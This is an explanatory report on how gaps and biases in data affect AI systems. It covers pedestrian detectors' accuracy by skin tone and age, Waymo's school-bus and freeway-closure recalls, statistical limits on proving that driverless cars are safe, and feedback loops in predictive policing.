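They tested eight detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The score was average precision (AP), which combines precision and detection rate across all confidence thresholds. A detector's box counts as correct only if it overlaps the annotator's box enough, measured by

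IoU = area covered by both boxes / area covered by either box

With a minimum IoU of 0.5, the average AP was 92.0% for lighter-skinned people and 91.4% for darker-skinned people. With a minimum of 0.75, the averages were 67.1% and 55.9%.

If a detector's box is the right size but shifted sideways by a fraction s of its width, the IoU is (1 − s)/(1 + s). The box passes the looser test if it is shifted by up to a third of its width, but the stricter test only if it is shifted by up to a seventh. The detectors therefore found people in both groups about equally well but placed the boxes less accurately around those with darker skin. A badly placed box may cause a car to misjudge where someone is, which is less dangerous than not detecting them at all.

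Some of the gap may come from differences in how the datasets label people. Bounding boxes in BDD100K often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while those in COCO generally do not. When the researchers trained one detector on BDD100K instead of COCO, its gap on the stricter test fell from 9.5 points to 6.3.

The sample was also small. Wilson and colleagues calculate that with 100 people, an AP could be off by as much as 17 points, more than the 11-point gap. All eight detectors did worse on darker skin in the stricter test, but they were all tested on the same 100 people, so the consistent results are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers also found the pattern in the larger training set, which somewhat strengthens the evidence. They estimate that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

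### Children missed almost twice as often

A larger test showed a clear gap in detection by age. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li and colleagues (2023) ran four general object detectors and four pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K. They added 16,070 labels for sex and 20,115 for age. Two people labelled each image, and a third settled disagreements. For skin tone, they used the 3,513 labels that Wilson's team had collected.

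| Average share of people missed | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men and boys | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women and girls | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

Every detector missed a larger share of children than of adults. Cascade R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 5% of adults but 27% of children. Only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children, but that is enough to establish a gap of 20 points. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) cites another study in which detectors missed children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

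The age gap is 22 points by day and 25 at night, but only 20 across all images, because about 26% of the labelled adults appear in night images, compared with 12% of the children. The harder night images therefore raise the adults' average more. Comparing the groups at the same time of day is fairer and shows a larger disadvantage for children.

Detectors missed men and women about equally often by day, but missed women 3.4 points more often at night.

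### How the skin-tone result changed

The study's first version, titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* and dated August 2023, reported that detectors were 7.5 percentage points less accurate for people with darker skin. The final version, presented at a conference in June 2025, reported that they were 0.4 points more accurate for people with darker skin.

New data probably does not explain the change. The study already had about 16,000 labels for sex, 20,000 for age and Wilson's skin-tone labels when Fernández Llorca and colleagues described it in December 2023. The researchers may have changed the detectors, how they ran them or how they counted detections, but it is unclear which.

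The final average also depends heavily on the choice of detectors. The four general detectors missed 6.2% of lighter-skinned people and 3.6% of darker-skinned people, while the four pedestrian detectors missed 54.1% of lighter-skinned people and 55.8% of darker-skinned people. These opposite gaps almost cancel out in the average, so replacing one or two detectors could change which group appears to be missed more often.

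The final result is consistent with Wilson's. *Bias Behind the Wheel* counts a person as detected if the IoU is above 0.5, and Wilson's team also found almost no gap at that threshold. But the two studies share many skin-tone labels, so they do not independently confirm each other. There is currently little evidence that detectors miss nearby people with darker skin more often than those with lighter skin by day. The evidence for night is much weaker, because the final study had only 119 darker-skinned people in night images and Wilson's test had 15.

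A newer detector, YOLO11, also showed little difference by skin tone. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), it found about 82 to 83% of people across demographic groups, and did slightly better on people with darker skin. But the test used general photographs, not images taken from cars.

### Why detectors miss children

The age gap is almost as large by day as at night, so darkness cannot be its main cause. Body size is a more likely cause. A 1.1-metre child 20 metres from the camera appears as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult 31 metres away. *Bias Behind the Wheel* reports that children and undetected people both tend to have small bounding boxes.

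That pattern fits the explanation but does not prove it, because children also differ from adults in proportions and behaviour. A better test would compare children and adults whose boxes are the same height. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a similar control when they studied posture, repeating their analysis on people at least 110 pixels tall.

If size explains the whole gap, sharper cameras may help more than extra pictures of children. The danger is the same whatever the cause. If a detector recognises people only once they reach a certain height in the image, the car in this example has to get 11 metres closer to the child than to an adult. At 50 km/h, that leaves 0.8 seconds less for braking.

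Detectors may also have seen too few children in training. Li's team cut the number of adults in its test to as little as a fifth, and the age gap remained, so unequal numbers in the test do not explain it. The team used the same detectors throughout, so it could not measure the effect of unequal numbers in training.

In the closest experiment on training, Wilson and colleagues retrained a detector so that errors on darker-skinned people counted three times as much. On the stricter test, its AP rose from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker skin and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter skin, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 points to 5.1. More varied pictures might have a larger effect, because giving the same pictures more weight adds no new people. To test this for age, researchers would need to train detectors on pictures with different numbers of children while keeping everything else the same.

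Common types of pedestrian can also be hard to detect. In 2025, Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from an extended version of EuroCity Persons. About 75% had straight elbows, yet the detectors were worse at finding them than at finding people with bent elbows. The detectors were also worse at finding people seen from the side, which is how someone crossing the road usually appears.

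Hiding a pedestrian's lower body hurt detection more than hiding the head. At one confidence setting, Cascade R-CNN's miss rate was about 6 percentage points higher when an ankle was hidden, but only 2.5 points higher when the nose was. This probably matters for children because a parked car hides their legs and often most of the rest of their body.

### People missing from the labels

Some pedestrians have no box, or one in the wrong place. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) rechecked 1,497 KITTI images that originally had 896 pedestrian boxes. They found 97 pedestrians without a box and 109 with a badly placed one, counting only clear cases that the labelling rules should have covered, for an error rate of at least 18%. Counting every visible pedestrian raises the rate to 49%, but that includes people whom the original annotators deliberately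 left out.

The same group later rechecked other kinds of object as well. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports that 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI had no label, again including the ignored regions. The figure was 11.1% in Cityscapes, the collection on which CityPersons is based. Most of the unlabelled objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together.

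Training treats an unlabelled pedestrian as background, so the detector learns to ignore similar figures. If the detector does find an unlabelled pedestrian during testing, the detection is counted as a mistake, as with the snares that rangers missed.

When Penquitt and colleagues tested detectors on the corrected KITTI labels, YOLOv8-L, trained on the original labels, fell from 74.7% to 26.7% AP. Grounding DINO, a general detector, rose from 29.2% to 39.4%. The researchers conclude that model rankings stayed largely stable across their four datasets, but on KITTI, Grounding DINO moved from fourth of six to first. These scores cover seven classes, including cars, so they do not measure the effect on pedestrians alone. On Cityscapes, where fewer labels were missing, all six detectors scored 2 to 10 points higher after the correction.

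Missing labels could also hide part of the age gap. Suppose a detector misses 44 of the 100 labelled children in a dataset. If the dataset also contains 20 unlabelled children and the detector misses 16 of them, its true miss rate is 60 out of 120, or 50%, but the measured rate is 44%.

Correcting labels quickly can make a dataset worse. In the 2025 study, asking 11 people whether each box contained a pedestrian took 38 seconds of work per box and introduced several hundred new errors. The most reliable method asked separately whether the figure was a real person and what the person was doing, which took about 48 answers and 125 seconds per box. Using detectors to suggest missing pedestrians saved time but overlooked up to 66% of the errors, because a detector can only suggest people it finds.

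### From public detectors to commercial cars

These miss rates do not show how often a commercial self-driving car fails to detect a child. Companies train their detectors on private data, and many cars combine cameras with lidar or radar. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should matter less, although a small child still reflects fewer laser pulses than an adult. The detectors in these studies were also tested on single images, while a car records many frames a second and may detect someone it missed in an earlier frame.

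Public datasets also go out of date. In *From Big Data to Fast Data*, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) point out that old recordings lack newer kinds of vehicle, and that data from one set of sensors may not suit a car with a different set. Companies could test whether their own systems detect children as well as adults, but outside researchers would need access to the cars' recordings and software to do the same.

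A car that detects all pedestrians equally well must still decide whether to stop for them. Human drivers yield differently depending on a pedestrian's race and gender, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) presents a test for the same bias in general-purpose language models that make driving decisions.

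## School buses and other rare situations for self-driving cars

Cars run by Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly detected school buses in Austin and Atlanta, stopped for them and then passed them illegally a few seconds later. In 2026, Waymo cars also drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. The official documents mostly point to causes other than a shortage of training examples, although such a shortage could explain these kinds of failures.

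### Driving past stopped school buses

Every American state forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has stopped with its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped on a side street beside a bus that was letting children off. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, past the stop arm. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) says that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and that similar earlier incidents were likely.

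Waymo gave its explanation in a recall report it filed in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

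Waymo's engineers found the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It knew of no collisions, and it linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. Austin's school district had counted more than 12 incidents by then, and NHTSA official Topka (2025) cites 19 from the district's records in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email of 24 November.

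### Violations after the software fix

The district could check the fix itself because it had cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's lawyer complained on 20 November of five violations since Waymo had announced the update on 5 November. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, but later violations are harder to excuse. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists them on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's count for the school year to 24. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but the company did not agree.

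The incident of 12 January had a different immediate cause from the one in the recall report. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", in effect supplying a wrong label, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

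Waymo had already begun collecting new data with the district. In early December it brought two cars to a district car park, where the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours of tests. Waymo said it was recording different light patterns and conditions. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. These are weak evidence that the new data didn't help, since Waymo was still reviewing the results in January.

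The tests suggest that Waymo thought its cars might misread some buses' lights, but the company has not named missing data as a cause. Its recordings included many ordinary school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says in CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars* that the company's cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week.

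In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo finished installing the fix. The fix therefore did not end the violations, though it may still have made them less frequent. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the fix and 25 in the following 35 school weeks, the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to 0.7, even though most of the incidents came after the fix. Outsiders cannot calculate the real rates because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

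Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and the police act on it.

### Driving into closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones that road authorities had scheduled. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo suspended freeway driving and later recalled 3,871 vehicles. The company says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

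By 29 June, all the cars had new software meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight and slow down when the car might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures in advance. On 29 July it began reopening freeway rides to the public, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another closure, this time on US Route 101 south of San Francisco (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A Waymo car also tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*,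 2026). Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

The company then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had been available: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Its cars stayed on city streets. By 30 November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

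Flooded roads had led to an earlier recall. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a faster road might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps.

None of these documents names a lack of training data as the cause:

| Failure | Explanation in the documents | Could missing data have contributed? |
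|---|---|---|
| Passing buses, autumn 2025 | New prediction method combined with a rule about priority vehicles | No sign of it |
| Passing a bus, 12 January 2026 | Wrong answer from a remote worker; investigation still open in March | Possibly, as the software needed help with the signals |
| Entering closures, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise closure signs | Possibly |
| Entering closures, May 2026 | Wrong priorities, failed recognition, or both | Possibly, for the failed recognition |
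| Flooded lanes, 2026 | Car slowed but did not stop after detecting water | No sign of it |

Even when a car failed to recognise something, more training examples may not be the best fix. A current list of planned closures could have kept the cars in Phoenix off the closed ramps without any retraining, although it would not help with an emergency closure.

### How many miles a rare event takes

Suppose developers want 1,000 recordings of an event that occurs once in 100,000 miles. On average, they have to drive

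1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million miles

Twenty test cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would need a century to drive 100 million miles. Waymo's fleet, at two million miles a week, would need 50 weeks. For an event ten times as rare, Waymo would need almost ten years at that pace, and by then the roads and the cars' sensors would have changed.

The 1,000 recordings would also cover driving conditions unevenly. If only 1% show the event at night in heavy rain, the developers have ten examples of that combination. If they keep a fifth of those for testing, they have eight for training and two for the test. Camera-trap projects have the same problem with rare species, but a driving company can send its cars to look for some events, such as roadworks.

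### What a record without failures can prove

Developers also need a great many miles to show that a failure is rare. Suppose a car has a chance p of failing on each mile, and the miles are independent. The chance of no failures in n miles is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The probability of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5% when pn is about 3, where p is the failure rate. A failure rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

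The rule of three applies to encounters as well as miles. Suppose Waymo's cars had approached a stopped bus 300 times in the Austin tests without a mistake. Their true failure rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. If the fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a week, that would allow 20 violations a week. To show that the rate is below one violation a week, the cars would need 6,000 encounters in a row without a failure. The fleet would have that many in three weeks of ordinary driving, but any failure could endanger children getting on or off a bus.

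Deaths are so rare that the numbers become enormous. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, start from a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, the cars would have to drive

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. By June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That is almost exactly RAND's distance, but it does not meet RAND's condition, because at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo car. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and someone in another vehicle was killed.

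The Waymo car was not at fault, but the death still counts in this comparison because the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or roughly 1.8 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo's cars have driven too few miles to show that they are less deadly than human drivers, and the data give no reason to think they are more deadly. RAND's rate for human drivers also covers all American roads, whereas Waymo drives mostly in cities.

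RAND's calculation also assumes that the cars' failure rate stays the same, but every software release can change it. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that made its cars drive past school buses, so those miles could not have revealed the fault.

### Waymo's crash record

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 270 million miles can support firmer conclusions about injuries. Fortune reports that Waymo found its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance.

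The comparison depends on choosing the right human drivers. Waymo's safety chief told the US Senate in February that the company compares equal mileage in the same cities, on the same types of road and in the same conditions (Peña, 2026, *Written Testimony*). He reported a fivefold reduction in injury crashes, or 80%, which is close to the later figure. He also cited a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re of the first 25 million miles, which estimated that injury claims fell by 92% and property-damage claims by 88%.

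These differences are large, and matching cities and roads removes the most obvious unfairness in the comparison. But Waymo still does or takes part in the analysis, and it supplies the mileage. Senator Ed Markey has proposed a law that would make companies report such data to NHTSA. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who testified at the same hearing, argued that a driverless car is only as safe as the company responsible for it, and wanted regulators to assess whether companies are trustworthy. Human drivers also leave many minor crashes unreported, so analysts have to estimate how many are missing. Underreporting matters less for serious injuries, for which Peña reported a tenfold reduction.

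An average over all injury crashes is also a poor guide to particular situations. None of the school-bus or construction incidents that led to the recalls added a crash to Waymo's total. Waymo probably drove most of the 270 million miles off freeways, since it opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and suspended them the following May.

Waymo had 24 violations in Austin, compared with more than 7,000 that the district recorded for all vehicles. These counts can't be compared fairly without knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, pointed out that about 98% of those cited in the first semester did not get a second citation. A fine can make one driver more careful, but all of Waymo's cars keep the same fault until the company corrects the software.

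### Recording rare cases on purpose

A car produces far more data than a company can store or label, so developers program it to save only certain moments. Reis and colleagues describe several kinds of trigger for saving a recording. A simple rule might save the seconds around any violent braking. Another trigger uses a model to recognise something of interest, such as a school bus. In "shadow mode", software runs without controlling the car, and the car saves a recording when the driver does something the software did not predict. More advanced triggers compare each new scene with the existing dataset and save it if it is different.

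Triggers reduce storage and labelling, but they do not make rare events happen more often. In the earlier example, the fleet still has to drive 100 million miles. If a trigger catches 80% of the events and also has one false alarm every 1,000 miles, the developers get 800 useful recordings mixed in with 100,000 false alarms. The 200 missed events are probably the most valuable. A trigger that depends on recognising a construction zone will not go off when the car fails to recognise one, so the dataset fills up with zones that the software can already handle.

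Recordings from outside the fleet can fill some of this gap. Austin's bus cameras recorded violations both before and after the fix, whether or not Waymo's software had noticed anything unusual. Staged tests like those in the district's car park can provide data on specific buses and lights within hours, but without the traffic, weather and children of a real street.

Companies also share some rare scenes publicly. Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025) contains 4,021 recorded segments, about 12 hours of driving, chosen to show situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. Smaller developers would struggle to collect such scenes themselves. A set of this size is useful for finding weaknesses and comparing models, but it is much too small to show that a car is safe. For example, if 40 of the segments showed one kind of roadworks, a model that handled all 40 correctly could still fail at about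 7% of such roadworks.

### Whether simulated cases carry over to the road

In a simulator, developers can repeat a dangerous scene thousands of times, changing the speed of a bus or the position of a cone, without endangering anyone. Reis and colleagues rate simulation as good for control, repeatability and cost but limited in accuracy, and they rate scenes from generative AI as poor in accuracy. They rate both as poor at covering rare events, and they rate real driving as limited in this respect. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because a developer can simulate an unusual road closure only after thinking of it or seeing a real one.

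Track tests offer some direct evidence that simulated results hold for real cars. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues simulated a car meeting a pedestrian, then repeated selected cases on a track with a real car and a dummy. Most cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and nearly all the safe ones were also safe. Simulation was therefore a good way to choose which cases to test. The experiment covered only one simple kind of encounter and did not examine whether training on simulated cases makes a car drive better.

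Waymo uses simulation, closed-course tests and real driving as part of a set of 12 methods for deciding whether its software is ready. In his testimony, Peña gives no figure for how well simulated results predict how the cars behave on the road, but he says the company releases no software update without this review. Both the August 2025 release that introduced the school-bus fault and the June 2026 update that was supposed to keep the cars out of construction zones would have gone through it.

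## Predicting crime from police records

Police departments usually have plenty of data. The Los Angeles police receive reports of about 180,000 crimes in a typical year, according to *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018). Companies have used such records to predict where the next crimes will happen, and officers patrol those places. A wrong prediction can leave one neighbourhood unprotected and expose people in another to needless stops and arrests.

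### What gets into the records

A crime enters a police database only if someone reports it or an officer discovers it, and an officer then records it. Victims and witnesses account for around 80% of reported crimes and police at the scene for about 6%, according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024).

Surveys that ask people about crimes they have suffered show how many are missing from police records. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) cites American figures from 2018. Victims told the police about 63% of robberies and 61% of aggravated assaults, but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and other sexual assaults.

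Officers can also distort the records. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) reports that the Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. In New York, some commanders went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, which kept the figures for serious crime low.

### From records to patrol maps

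Place-based prediction divides a city into small boxes and estimates how much crime each will have. The best-known product, PredPol, borrowed its method from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely. Burglars, similarly, often return to the same streets. PredPol's published model gives each box an expected number of crimes per day:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

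μ is the box's usual rate, and tᵢ is the time of each past crime there. θ is the number of further crimes that one crime is expected to trigger, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. Suppose μ is 0.02, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. A burglary yesterday adds about 0.018 to today's rate, nearly doubling it, while a burglary 30 days ago adds only 0.001.

The boxes with the highest rates go on the patrol map. In a Los Angeles trial, officers in each police division got 20 boxes a day to patrol when they had time. Each box was 500 feet (about 150 metres) on a side.

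The formula does not include race or income. But every tᵢ is the time of a recorded crime, so a box where people seldom call the police gets a low rate even if it has a lot of crime.

### Drug crime in Oakland

To measure the bias in police records, researchers need an estimate of crime that doesn't come from the police. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use in Oakland, California, by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

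They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, with more users where more people live. In the 2010 police records, however, drug arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Police following its predictions would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the rate of white people. Estimated drug use was about the same in all groups.

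In a second simulation, officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and these crimes went into the next day's data. The predicted crime rate in the targeted places then rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

The independent estimate is rough because it applies national patterns of drug use to one city and maps where users live. Police may make many arrests where dealers sell instead. If street dealing is more concentrated than drug use, that would explain part of the difference.

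PredPol also objected that it did not predict drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. The experiment therefore demonstrates what the algorithm does with biased records, but not how any police department used it. Some critics of the experiment added that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum answers in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the department's crime reports.

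### How one district can attract every patrol

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analyzed this feedback loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their simplest model has one officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the officer goes to one district, chosen at random with odds set by the number of crimes on record in each. The officer records any crime found there, but crimes in the other district go unrecorded that day.

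Suppose districts A and B have the same amount of crime, but A starts with 60 recorded crimes and B with 40. A will then get 60% of the patrols and, on average, 60% of the new records. The split therefore stays at about 60 to 40, and collecting more data doesn't correct it.

If the true crime rates differ even slightly, the split of patrols changes over time. Suppose a day's patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 11/21 of them, or 52.4%, to B, but Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all of them.

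A simplified version shows why. Suppose the police start with equal patrols and then divide each round's patrols according to the crimes found in the round before. After one round, B has 52.4% of the finds and gets 52.4% of the patrols, which is correct. But B now has more patrols as well as more crime per patrol, so its share of the next finds is 54.8%. The ratio of B's patrols to A's grows by a factor of 1.1 every round:

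| Rounds completed | Patrols in A | Patrols in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 27.8% | 72.2% |
| 25 | 8.5% | 91.5% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 99.2% |

By the end, more than 99% of recorded crime comes from B, although B has only 10% more crime than A.

How fast this happens depends on how long the police keep old records in the model. In the table, each round's finds replace all the earlier ones. If the police keep every record, new finds change the totals less and less. On average, A's records would then have to grow by a factor of more than three billion before B had nine patrols for each one in A, which would never happen in any city. If B had twice as much crime as A, however, a ninefold increase would be enough.

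PredPol relies on recent records, which makes a runaway loop more plausible. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in the two Oakland districts with the most drug records, discarding 1% of the old records each round. The district with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols, but it eventually received 100%. When they used PredPol's algorithm, trained on the previous 180 days, the split varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct figure.

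### Correcting for where the police went

The proposed correction discards more of the crimes that officers find in heavily patrolled districts. Suppose district A gets 900 patrols and district B gets 100, and a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either district. The police find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. They then keep each crime from A with a probability of 10%, which is B's share of patrols, and each crime from B with a probability of 90%, which is A's share. On average, this leaves 9 crimes in each district, which is correct because a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either one.

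This throws away 82 of the 100 finds. An alternative is to keep them all and divide each district's count by its share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Each find in B then counts nine times as much as one in A, so a couple of lucky arrests there can change the estimate a lot.

In the Oakland simulations, discarding finds brought the average split close to the correct one, even with PredPol's algorithm. But the method assumes that a patrol finds the same fraction of crime in every district. How much officers find depends on how hard they look, as it does for rangers searching for snares. If officers in district A stop twice as many people per patrol, they may find twice as much crime there, and the method would not remove that difference from the data.

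It also requires a log of where officers went. When journalists asked 38 police departments for such logs, only Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied them for a long enough period, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). Most of the others said they didn't have the data or that it wasn't public.

### Do victim reports avoid the loop?

PredPol and a competitor, HunchLab, have said that they rely on crimes reported by victims, such as burglaries. People can report a burglary whether or not an officer is nearby, so patrols have much less influence on these records.

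Ensign and colleagues stress that adding reported crimes does not completely remove the error, but their formula suggests that it removes most of it. If reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight in the example above, B ends up with 53.6% of patrols instead of the correct 52.4%. For the two Oakland districts, the figure is 59.9% instead of 56.7%. Both errors are small compared with sending every patrol to one district. However, in their simulations of PredPol's actual algorithm, the loop remained a problem even with many reported crimes.

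The formula also assumes that victims everywhere report the same share of crimes. Akpinar and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, using a 2014 survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia:

| District | Victims per 100 residents in six months | Share of victims who reported | Reporting victims per 100 residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18 | 13% | 2.3 |
| Antonio Nariño | 15 | 33% | 5.0 |
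| Kennedy | 13 | 28% | 3.6 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 12 | 15% | 1.8 |

Usaquén had the highest share of victims in the city, but its police records would suggest less than half as much crime per resident as in Antonio Nariño.

The researchers simulated six years of crime to match the survey and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported crimes. Each day, the model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares where it predicted the most crime. It picked 20% of the correct number of squares in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to be picked. The simulation included no patrols, so the error came entirely from differences in how much crime was reported.

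Dividing the predictions by each district's reporting rate gave most districts about the right number of squares, but often selected the wrong squares. Suppose one square in Usaquén has ten crimes and the next has five. With 13% reporting, there is a 25% chance that nobody reports any of the ten. The first square's count would then stay at zero after the correction, while a single report in the second would count as 1/0.13, or 7.7 crimes. Fixing this would take a separate survey for each of hundreds of squares.

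The American government found in 2012 that Black, Latino and lower-income victims were more likely to report crimes than white and higher-income victims, as The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) points out. Where this is true, relying on victim reports would send extra patrols to poorer areas.

A police department without a survey can still look for suspicious records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting with that of areas with similar crime patterns. If an area's reporting is unusual, someone should check its records, but the comparison does not measure how much crime is missing from them.

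### Is the software worse than an ordinary crime map?

Many departments already send patrols to "hot spots" on simple maps of past crime, which can create the same loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol's method with two such maps in Baltimore, one based on a month of records and one on a year. The study simulated 300 days in eight scenarios, varying the number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents reported crimes. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting a crime in the same neighbourhood.

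PredPol's method detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight scenarios. In five, it also had the smallest gap between the average shares of officers in Black and white neighbourhoods. But bias developed quickly, and the researchers warn that a longer simulation might reverse the result. By the last day, the map based on a year of records was the most accurate in six scenarios.

In some scenarios in the Baltimore study, the feedback loop drew officers towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland, so results from one city may not hold in another. The Baltimore study also treated recorded crimes as all crimes, so it measures the bias the feedback loop adds, but not the bias already in the records.

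### Records made by unlawful policing

Both the correction for patrols and the use of victim reports assume that the recorded events happened. Richardson and colleagues looked at 13 American jurisdictions that used or developed predictive systems around the time investigators or courts found corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing there. In nine, data from the period of misconduct was available to the predictive system. The evidence for the other four was inconclusive.

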